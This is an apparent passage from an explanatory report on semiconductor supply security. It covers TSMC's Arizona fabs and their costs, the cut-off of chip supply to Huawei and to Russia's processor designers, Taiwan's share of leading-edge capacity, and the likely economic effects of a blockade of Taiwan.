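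At a groundbreaking ceremony on 4 December 2026, President Trump put TSMC's total investment in Arizona at $365 billion. TSMC replied that the total was still $265 billion and that its chairman had been referring to the $100 billion announced in July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

Even the lower figure is over four times TSMC's capital budget for 2026, and the company is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. When asked for a timetable in July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it would depend on the market. The pledge is best understood as a plan that TSMC can slow if demand weakens.

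The table combines dates from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Facility | Node | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025; machines due from late 2026; volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
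| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Machines due from September 2027; volume production planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Not given | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth fab | Not given | Groundbreaking in December 2026; no production date |
| First packaging plant | – | Early construction work began in 2026 |

TSMC also plans to make A14 chips in Arizona, but has not said when. It will start making 3 nm chips there about five years after it began making them in volume in Taiwan. For now, the site makes no leading-edge chips, though it makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. After TSMC finishes everything it has announced, about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond should be in Arizona, according to figures from the City of Phoenix in TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026).

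TSMC's first Arizona fab appears to work well. The City of Phoenix says its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, and in October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said early yields were about four percentage points higher. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) advises caution about that second comparison, because TSMC had already been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for more than two years and could transfer a mature process. Most of the early Arizona chips were also small, around 100 square millimetres, while a fab in Taiwan was making Nvidia processors of nearly 800 square millimetres.

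If a wafer averages one randomly placed fatal defect per ten square centimetres, about 90 per cent of 100-square-millimetre chips will work, but only 45 per cent of 800-square-millimetre ones. Two equally good fabs could therefore report very different yields if they make chips of different sizes.

### What costs four or five times as much?

TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC that building a fab costs roughly four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, TrendForce reports. This must refer only to construction, not the machines, because five times IBS's $28 billion figure would be $140 billion, and TSMC budgeted $65 billion for its first three Arizona fabs together.

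Patel and colleagues divide TSMC's construction work into three parts: the foundations and shell, the cleanroom with its pipes and electrical systems, and the connections to the machines. All three need local labour and permits. Permits take about twice as long as in Taiwan, and in July 2026 Huang told Lee and Blanchard of Reuters that Arizona was short of construction workers. The machines come from the same suppliers wherever the fab is, so their price should differ much less than construction costs.

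The effect on the whole fab depends on how much of its cost is construction:

cost of US fab ÷ cost of Taiwanese fab = 1 + s × (m − 1)

Here s is construction's share of a fab's cost in Taiwan, and m is the US cost of construction divided by the Taiwanese cost. Suppose a $28 billion fab in Taiwan consists of $4 billion of construction and $24 billion of machines. If construction costs 4.5 times as much in Arizona, it comes to $18 billion, and the whole fab costs $42 billion, or 1.5 times as much.

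The difference per wafer is smaller still, because a building lasts longer than the machines. If the owner spreads the cost of the machines over five years and the building over 20, the capital cost of a wafer at full output is about $8,300 in Taiwan and $9,500 in Arizona, a rise of 14 per cent. Construction prices don't affect the cost of materials and power, which also go into each wafer. If the owner had to recover the cost of the building in five years too, the capital cost would rise by half.

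TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) uses a detailed model of tools and process steps to estimate that a wafer costs TSMC less than 10 per cent more to process in Arizona. In this model, equipment accounts for well over two-thirds of the cost and labour for less than 2 per cent. Even if US workers cost three times as much, their wages would add no more than 4 per cent.

That estimate may be too low. Wccftech reports that depreciation per wafer is four times higher in the United States, partly because the fabs there make fewer wafers. That gap should shrink as TSMC fills the site.

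TSMC's forecasts also suggest a cost difference of more than 10 per cent. The company expects new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. In mid-2026, TSMC spent about 32 cents on production for every dollar of sales. If overseas fabs made a fifth of its sales at the same prices, a 3.5-point reduction would mean their costs were a little over 50 per cent higher than in Taiwan. But the one-fifth share is an assumption, and the forecast also includes the costs of starting production and TSMC's fabs in Japan and Germany.

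Customers pay a smaller premium. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that chips from Arizona cost up to 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US-Made TSMC Chips Are 20% More Expensive Than Taiwanese Ones*. On a $30,000 wafer with 500 working phone processors, 20 per cent would add $12 to the cost of each processor. That would matter little to a defence ministry, though it might matter to a maker of cheap phones.

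### What a home address changes

Access improves the most. A fab in Arizona can keep running if ships can't leave Taiwan, at least until it needs something from abroad. The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to make companies in the country put defence orders first, which it can't do to a fab in Taiwan.

But the fab still needs scanners and spare parts from ASML in the Netherlands. Patel and colleagues found that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not yet opened facilities in Arizona, so the site relied largely on materials and engineering from Asia. Local supplies can fail too. In 2025 an outage at a nearby Linde gas plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. The fab's quarterly profit reportedly fell from $140 million to $1.4 million.

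The main advantage of a home fab for confidentiality is legal. A government can restrict who sees a layout, require background checks and prosecute theft. These powers are weaker if the foundry sends the layout abroad or lets engineers in another country open it. About 87 per cent of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, and the Arizona site depends on their expertise. The export rules that delayed the military GPS chip also apply to foreign engineers in Phoenix, so moving the fab doesn't remove the need for licences.

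A dishonest employee can copy or alter a layout in any country. Matthew Hicks, the A2 researcher, told Semiconductor Engineering that it would be "unrealistic" to think spies could not recruit people at an American foundry. Domestic fabs also use the same third-party circuit blocks as foreign ones. Jason Oberg, a co-founder of the security company Cycuity, said there was little transparency about how secure those blocks were.

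Packaging is a larger gap, because Coleman's panel thought tampering was much more likely during packaging and testing than during wafer fabrication. Arizona's wafers still go to Taiwan for cutting, testing and packaging, according to Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026). That blog post was written with AI help and is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with TSMC having only begun early work on its first Arizona packaging plant. If the panel was right, the United States has brought home a fairly safe step and left riskier ones abroad. A buyer worried mainly about tampering might prefer a chip made in Taiwan and packaged in the United States.

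Location makes little direct difference to availability, since a chip with a hidden shutdown circuit would fail wherever it was made. A home fab could still help indirectly, because inspectors can visit it and courts can order it to hand over production records, though the records are useful only if somebody examines them.

Ownership matters as well as location. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan, so its Arizona fabs depend on the parent company for each new node. Intel is the only American company that both develops and makes leading-edge chips, so the US government has only one possible supplier if it wants a domestic fab with an American owner.

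### Relying on Intel

In November 2025 Blessing, writing for the Potomac Institute, warned that the Department of Defense was unprepared for decisions Intel might make for commercial reasons. He doubted both Intel's long-term commitment to 18A and the viability of its foundry business. If Intel phased out 18A, the department could be left with designs that no other fab can make. He recommended planning alternatives and forming a user group that would receive regular updates on Intel's plans.

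The department has good reason to take this seriously because it has already lost its leading-edge supplier twice, when IBM sold its fabs and when GlobalFoundries stopped developing new nodes.

Intel's position has improved since the warning. It is reportedly moving 80 to 90 per cent of the production of the main processor tile in Nova Lake, an upcoming PC chip, back from TSMC to 18A. This should keep 18A busy even without outside customers. In July, weeks after reports that Intel might abandon its next node, 14A, the company committed to high-volume production on it in 2028. In November it announced an outside customer for 18A.

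The yield figures are harder to interpret. In July TrendForce relayed a report that 18A yields had reached as much as 85 per cent, but in November Intel's chief executive gave a figure of 70 per cent. The two figures may refer to different chips or measures, and it would be unwise to plan a weapons programme around the higher one.

The foundry business is still losing a lot of money, with an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. All of the Secure Enclave funding would cover less than five months of losses at that rate. Only $293 million of the business's $5.8 billion in revenue that quarter, or about 5 per cent, came from outside customers.

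The government's stake in Intel gives it some influence over a sale of the foundry business, but its right to buy more shares doesn't require Intel to keep any particular process running, even though weapons can stay in service for decades. TSMC's Arizona site could be an alternative once it makes 2 nm chips, but the department would have to pay to redo the physical design of any chip it moved from Intel.

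### Is the subsidy worth it?

The best argument for the subsidies is that they insure the whole economy against chip shortages. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate by the director of the National Economic Council that the 2021 shortage cost the United States 1 per cent of its GDP, or about $240 billion. If the CHIPS Act's $39 billion reduced the chance of another such loss by 16 percentage points, it would pay for itself.

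That shortage mostly involved older chips, and a 3 nm fab would not have ended it. Patel and colleagues expect losing advanced chips to be far worse. If it were ten times as costly, reducing the chance of such a loss by 1.6 percentage points would be enough. The argument is reasonable for an economy that depends so heavily on TSMC, but it assumes the new fabs could replace a useful share of the lost supply, which they can't yet do without foreign packaging and materials.

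Morris Chang, TSMC's founder and the best-known critic of the American effort, called it "a very expensive exercise in futility" and thought tens of billions of dollars would not be enough. He was drawing on TSMC's experience in Washington state, where it started a fab in 1996 with three customers and nearly every cost exceeded the estimate. TSMC took four years to get operations under control, and profit margins remained 20 to 25 per cent below those on identical products from Taiwan.

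The Arizona fab has so far done better than Chang expected. Chen reports that it was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. But a profitable fab can also be an argument against subsidy, since TSMC might have built it anyway. Huang insisted in a BBC interview carried by MyJoyOnline that TSMC expands abroad because customers want it to, not because governments ask. Chang, however, had said that TSMC built in Arizona "at the urging of the U.S. government".

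Each account may be true of a different stage. The US government seems to have mattered more at the start, when TSMC had little commercial reason to leave Taiwan. The grant of up to $6.6 billion was about 10 per cent of the $65 billion plan but is only 2.5 per cent of the current one, so it can't explain much of the recent growth. Demand for AI chips, the tax credit and political pressure probably explain more. The Commerce Department credits a trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026.

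US policy has since begun to move away from subsidising foundries. Cytera (2026) welcomes this change in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He argues that the United States will never be self-sufficient in chips and should build capacity at the bottlenecks in the supply chain, relying on allies for the rest. His main evidence is $874 million in awards proposed for seven companies in July 2026. They include up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to develop optical data links, up to $245 million for Kepler to develop AI memory, and up to $140 million for Multibeam to develop equipment for stacking and connecting chips.

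The sum is only about 2 per cent of the $39 billion, and the awards were still letters of intent when the government announced them. But two of the awards address weaknesses that a new fab does not fix. Multibeam's equipment is for packaging, and another company, OBSIDIA, would develop software to detect counterfeit or malicious components, wherever they were made.

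## What happens if a foundry's country cuts off supply?

The buyer stops receiving chips and usually can't replace them quickly, because a chip layout made for one foundry's process doesn't work on another's. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of sabotage at a foundry, but TSMC cut off Huawei in 2020 and Russia's processor designers in 2022. Both times the fabs were in Taiwan, but the pressure came first from the United States, which controls technology that TSMC needs.

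### Huawei loses its chipmaker

The Chinese company Huawei designs its own Kirin phone processors, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC used to make the best of them. The United States cut Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019. On 15 May 2020 it extended the ban to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei with certain American software and technology, according to Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Caught in the Crossfire as US Renews Focus on Huawei* (2020). TSMC then needed an American licence to supply Huawei with these chips.

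Caixin Global (2020) reports that TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, in May 2020. Shipments ended in mid-September. Huawei had four months to take delivery and received 8.8 million of the 15 million 5 nm chips it had ordered, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. In August, Richard Yu, who ran Huawei's consumer business, said the company's phones had "no chip supply" (Fortune, 2020).

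Huawei turned to SMIC, but the processor in its late-2025 flagship phone was still less dense than the 5 nm chips TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020, according to Reuters' *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* (2025).

Its products are not as far behind as its manufacturing. Tom's Hardware reports that the same processor performs about as well as the best phone chips of three years earlier, though it uses much more energy than modern rivals. Huawei is also trying to make its chips faster through design, by shortening the distance signals travel (Deng (2026), in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*). In September 2026 it said its latest phone chip had no US-made components (Amir (2026), in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). That claim doesn't necessarily cover the machines used to make the chip.

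Some chips also reached Huawei despite the ban. In October 2024 TSMC discovered that Huawei had ended up with chips made for another customer, a Taiwanese official told AFP (Fortune (2024)). TSMC stopped supplying that customer and told the American and Taiwanese authorities. It seems that foundries and their customers can have equal trouble checking each other.

### Russia's processors stay in Taiwan

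Russia's two main processor designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics, had almost all their chips made on TSMC's 28 nm process, according to *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (Urusov, 2023). The Russian military used MCST's Elbrus processors. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, TSMC reportedly told Russian companies that it was suspending sales (ITPro, *AMD, Intel and TSMC reportedly block chip sales to Russia*).

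After the United States banned exports to Russia of chips made with American equipment or intellectual property, Taiwan added its own limits in June. Taiwan's limits covered any chip that ran faster than 25 MHz, had more than 144 pins or processed 32 bits or more at a time, which included almost every modern processor.

Baikal had ordered more than 200,000 processors and received about 60,000. Its chief executive, Andrey Evdokimov, said in 2025 that over 150,000 finished or partly finished chips were still in Taiwan and that Baikal had not got its money back (www1.ru's *Taiwan's TSMC "Threw" Russian Processor Developer Baikal in 2022* (2025)). Russian companies built only 23,000 computers, servers and storage systems with Russian-designed chips in 2022. The digital minister said they would have built many more if the missing processors had arrived (Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering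 ‘Russian’ Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022)).

Finding another foundry was difficult. Urusov says moving a TSMC design elsewhere is only slightly easier than developing a new chip. SMIC was an obvious candidate, but in March 2022 the US commerce secretary threatened to essentially shut it down if it supplied Russia. British sanctions also stopped Baikal from licensing ARM's processor technology for its next-generation chips. When Baikal had processors packaged in Russia, about half were defective, according to TechSpot's *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate*.

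In 2022 the minister hoped that Russia would start making processors by 2028. Evdokimov said in 2025 that the country couldn't make Baikal's chips without international help, though work on a 28 nm process had begun. Russia is therefore still trying to develop the node it lost access to in 2022, while TSMC has moved on to 2 nm.

Huawei recovered further than Russia's chip designers because it had four months' warning and a large foundry at home, while they had only a few days' warning and no domestic fab that could make their chips.

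### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan?

Taiwan's share is between about half and nine-tenths, depending on what one counts. The table uses figures from Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, Bloomberg Economics (2026), van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, the OECD's *The chip landscape*, and Focus Taiwan.

| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
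|---|---|---|
| Logic chips below 10 nm, from a 2021 industry report | 92% | Rhodium Group |
| Capacity for cutting-edge logic chips, 2024 | 62% | Bloomberg Economics |
| Capacity that uses EUV, from an older TrendForce count | 80% | van Gerven |
| Capacity for logic chips below 20 nm, September 2025 | Less than 56% | Calculated from OECD |
| Revenue of contract chipmakers at all nodes, second quarter of 2026 (TSMC only) | 72.5% | TrendForce, in Focus Taiwan |

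The OECD puts Taiwan's capacity below 20 nm at 1.55 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Taiwan has 56 per cent of the three combined, so its share of world capacity must be lower. In modern 12-inch wafers, Taiwan's figure is about 690,000 a month, the capacity of about 14 fabs of the size IBS modelled.

None of these figures is for 2 nm chips alone. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The popular figure of 90 per cent therefore looks out of date for the newest node, although TSMC may well have overtaken both companies since then.

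Bloomberg's 62 per cent is the most useful figure for estimating what the world would lose in a blockade, because it is fairly recent and measures capacity in Taiwan. But it understates the loss for some buyers. TSMC is the only maker of Nvidia's advanced AI processors and Apple's iPhone processors, according to the Daily Herald's *Iran war choke-points begin to cast doubt on global chip supply*.

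### What a blockade would stop

A full blockade would stop Taiwan from exporting finished chips and importing fuel, chemicals and spare parts. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories elsewhere to run out within weeks. Arizona's output would also fall, as long as its wafers go to Taiwan for packaging.

The fabs would also run short of energy, because Taiwan imports about 97 per cent of its supply. In 2024 S&P Global reported that Taiwan had enough natural gas for 10 to 11 days, coal for about 39 and oil for about 146. The government is raising the minimum gas reserve to 14 days in 2027. More gas is normally on its way by ship, but a blockade would stop those ships.

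Gas fuels more than 40 per cent of Taiwan's power plants. If gas ran short, the authorities would probably ration electricity and supply the fabs first, but Oxford Economics expects this to protect chip production only temporarily. Fabs also use helium for cooling and other steps, and it has no good substitute. In April 2026 Taiwan had no national stockpile of it. Tom's Hardware reports that chipmakers held enough for a few weeks.

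Wafers already in production would not help customers much. A wafer takes about three months to make, so a fab that starts 50,000 a month has about 150,000 in production at any time. If power and materials lasted, the fab could finish them, but the blockade would keep them on the island. A sudden loss of power or gas could ruin some of them, as the Linde outage did in Arizona. After the blockade ended, a fab that had stood idle would need months to start exporting again.

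The war in Iran provided a partial test in March 2026, when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz interrupted shipments of gas and helium from Qatar. Taiwan found enough gas elsewhere for March and April, and TSMC said it expected no significant effect. Tom's Hardware reported that some chipmakers were nevertheless running short of supplies by the third week. In July Taiwan's economy ministry rejected a warning from Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026)). But the Hormuz closure is weak evidence for the ministry's position, because Taiwan could still import fuel from other countries, which a blockade would prevent.

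### What the damage estimates assume

Published estimates for a blockade range from about $2 trillion to $6 trillion, partly because they measure different things. The table also includes figures that the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, published on its website, Vision of Humanity.

| Scenario | Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Over $2 trillion | Yearly economic activity at risk | Rhodium Group |
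| Blockade | $2.7 trillion | Cost to the world economy | Vision of Humanity |
| Blockade lasting a year | 5.3% of world GDP, or about $5.9 trillion | GDP lost in the first year | Bloomberg Economics |
| Full-scale conflict | $10 trillion | Cost to the world economy | Vision of Humanity |
| US–China war lasting a year | $10.6 trillion | GDP lost in the first year | Bloomberg Economics |

Rhodium's figure, based on research from 2022, includes up to $1.6 trillion in revenue at companies that use Taiwanese chips. It leaves out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects, and is not a forecast of lost GDP. Rhodium assumed that an industry that bought, say, 40 per cent of its chips from TSMC would lose 40 per cent of its revenue.

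Bloomberg similarly assumes that output of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60 per cent and output of cars and home electronics by 30 per cent, roughly in line with the loss of chips. It then adds a shock to financial markets and 50 per cent tariffs between the United States and China.

The true loss could be larger or smaller. A carmaker can't finish a car that lacks one essential chip. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that switching to a new chip can mean changing the software and certifying it again. But companies would put scarce chips into their most valuable products, so revenue might fall by less than the supply of chips.

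The length of the blockade matters at least as much. Bloomberg assumed a year-long blockade to make its scenarios comparable, but expects a real one to end much sooner. If the damage were proportional to time, a three-month blockade would cost about 1.3 per cent of world GDP, or $1.5 trillion. The real figure would probably be higher, since the fabs would take months to recover. Bloomberg also considers a total blockade unlikely.

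### AI processors and weapons

AI companies would be among the hardest hit. Rivals Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI all depend on Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers there, and that OpenAI chose TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first AI chip. AI data centres already equipped with processors would keep running, but their owners would struggle to expand.

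The dependence of particular weapons is harder to document because armed forces seldom publish lists of the chips inside them. Many weapons use FPGAs, and AMD, which bought the FPGA maker Xilinx in 2022, has no fabs and relies heavily on TSMC. This links military equipment to the foundry that makes AI processors, but it doesn't show how many weapons need a chip that only Taiwan can make. The evidence is firmer for the US Department of Defense as a whole. Blessing notes that the department's trusted-foundry contracts guarantee nothing more advanced than 12 nm.

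A cut-off would delay new weapons and make repairs harder, but it would not disable weapons already in service. Russia's computer makers had similar problems when they could not get Elbrus processors. Defence ministries, unlike phone makers, have the option of stockpiling chips. If a ministry needed 1,000 leading-edge wafers a year, a five-year stock would cost about $150 million at IBS's forecast price, or about half a per cent of the price of a 2 nm fab. Stockpiling works well for a missile whose design will stay the same for decades, but it is much less useful for AI processors, which soon become outdated, or for a weapon whose chips nobody has designed yet.

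### China's doubts about Nvidia

China also distrusts foreign chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip designed to meet US rules on exports to China. The regulator cited proposals by American lawmakers to make advanced chips report their location. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August it added that they had no kill switches either, and that building them in would help hackers.

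The regulator published no technical evidence, so there is little reason to believe the specific allegation. But Nvidia couldn't easily disprove it, because a Chinese buyer doesn't have the H20's layout and can't check the chip against it the way the Bochum researchers checked their chips. The complaint was also about Nvidia, the chip's designer, rather than TSMC, its manufacturer.

China has since moved further away from foreign chips, though mainly because it might lose access to them. In December 2026, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives because of new US restrictions. Shilov (2026), in *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*, reported that China's commerce ministry has considered banning local companies from using foreign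 foundries. Taiwan has been considering curbs on AI chip sales to China, though its leaders are uneasy about restricting such an important industry (The Business Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China*, 2026).

### Does mutual dependence prevent conflict?

Many people call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", on the theory that neither China nor the United States would risk losing it. Bloomberg estimates that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would cost China 8.9 per cent of its GDP and the United States 3.2 per cent. This gives the theory some support, since China would harm itself more than it harmed the United States.

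*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that Taiwan's protection from invasion comes more from TSMC's suppliers than from TSMC itself. If TSMC could make chips using only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a reason to seize its fabs and run them. But the fabs need EUV scanners from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and design software from several countries. An invader that captured the fabs would lose these suppliers. This is a good argument that conquest would not give China a working leading-edge industry, but it doesn't rule out an invasion for other reasons.

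The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that China wanted Taiwan long before AI made its fabs so valuable. It also cites China's plans to stop using foreign foundries as a sign that Beijing already expects to manage without them. The political scientist Dale Copeland, whose work Pham and Scholten discuss, argues that trade restrains a country only while its leaders expect the trade to continue. If he is right, export controls weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry, because a China that can no longer buy Taiwan's best chips has less to lose from stopping their production.

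Dependence on Taiwan's chips can also put pressure on the United States, a risk Goldstein (2026) warns about in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. China wouldn't need a full blockade to exploit this dependence. Bloomberg describes a customs regime in which China inspects only some of the ships bound for Taiwan. That could frighten chip buyers and raise costs without provoking the response that a blockade would.

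The record so far better supports the view that dependence invites coercion than the view that it deters war. The United States used its hold over chipmaking technology against both Huawei and Russia, and Russia invaded Ukraine even though TSMC made almost all its processors. Russia is a poor test of whether dependence on foreign chips deters war, since processors were a small part of its economy and it may not have expected to lose them. The long peace in the Taiwan Strait is consistent with such deterrence, but military deterrence and China's own caution could also explain it. Mutual dependence probably discourages an all-out blockade, which would badly hurt both sides. It does much less to discourage export bans and selective inspections, which let a government hurt its rival while doing far less harm to itself.
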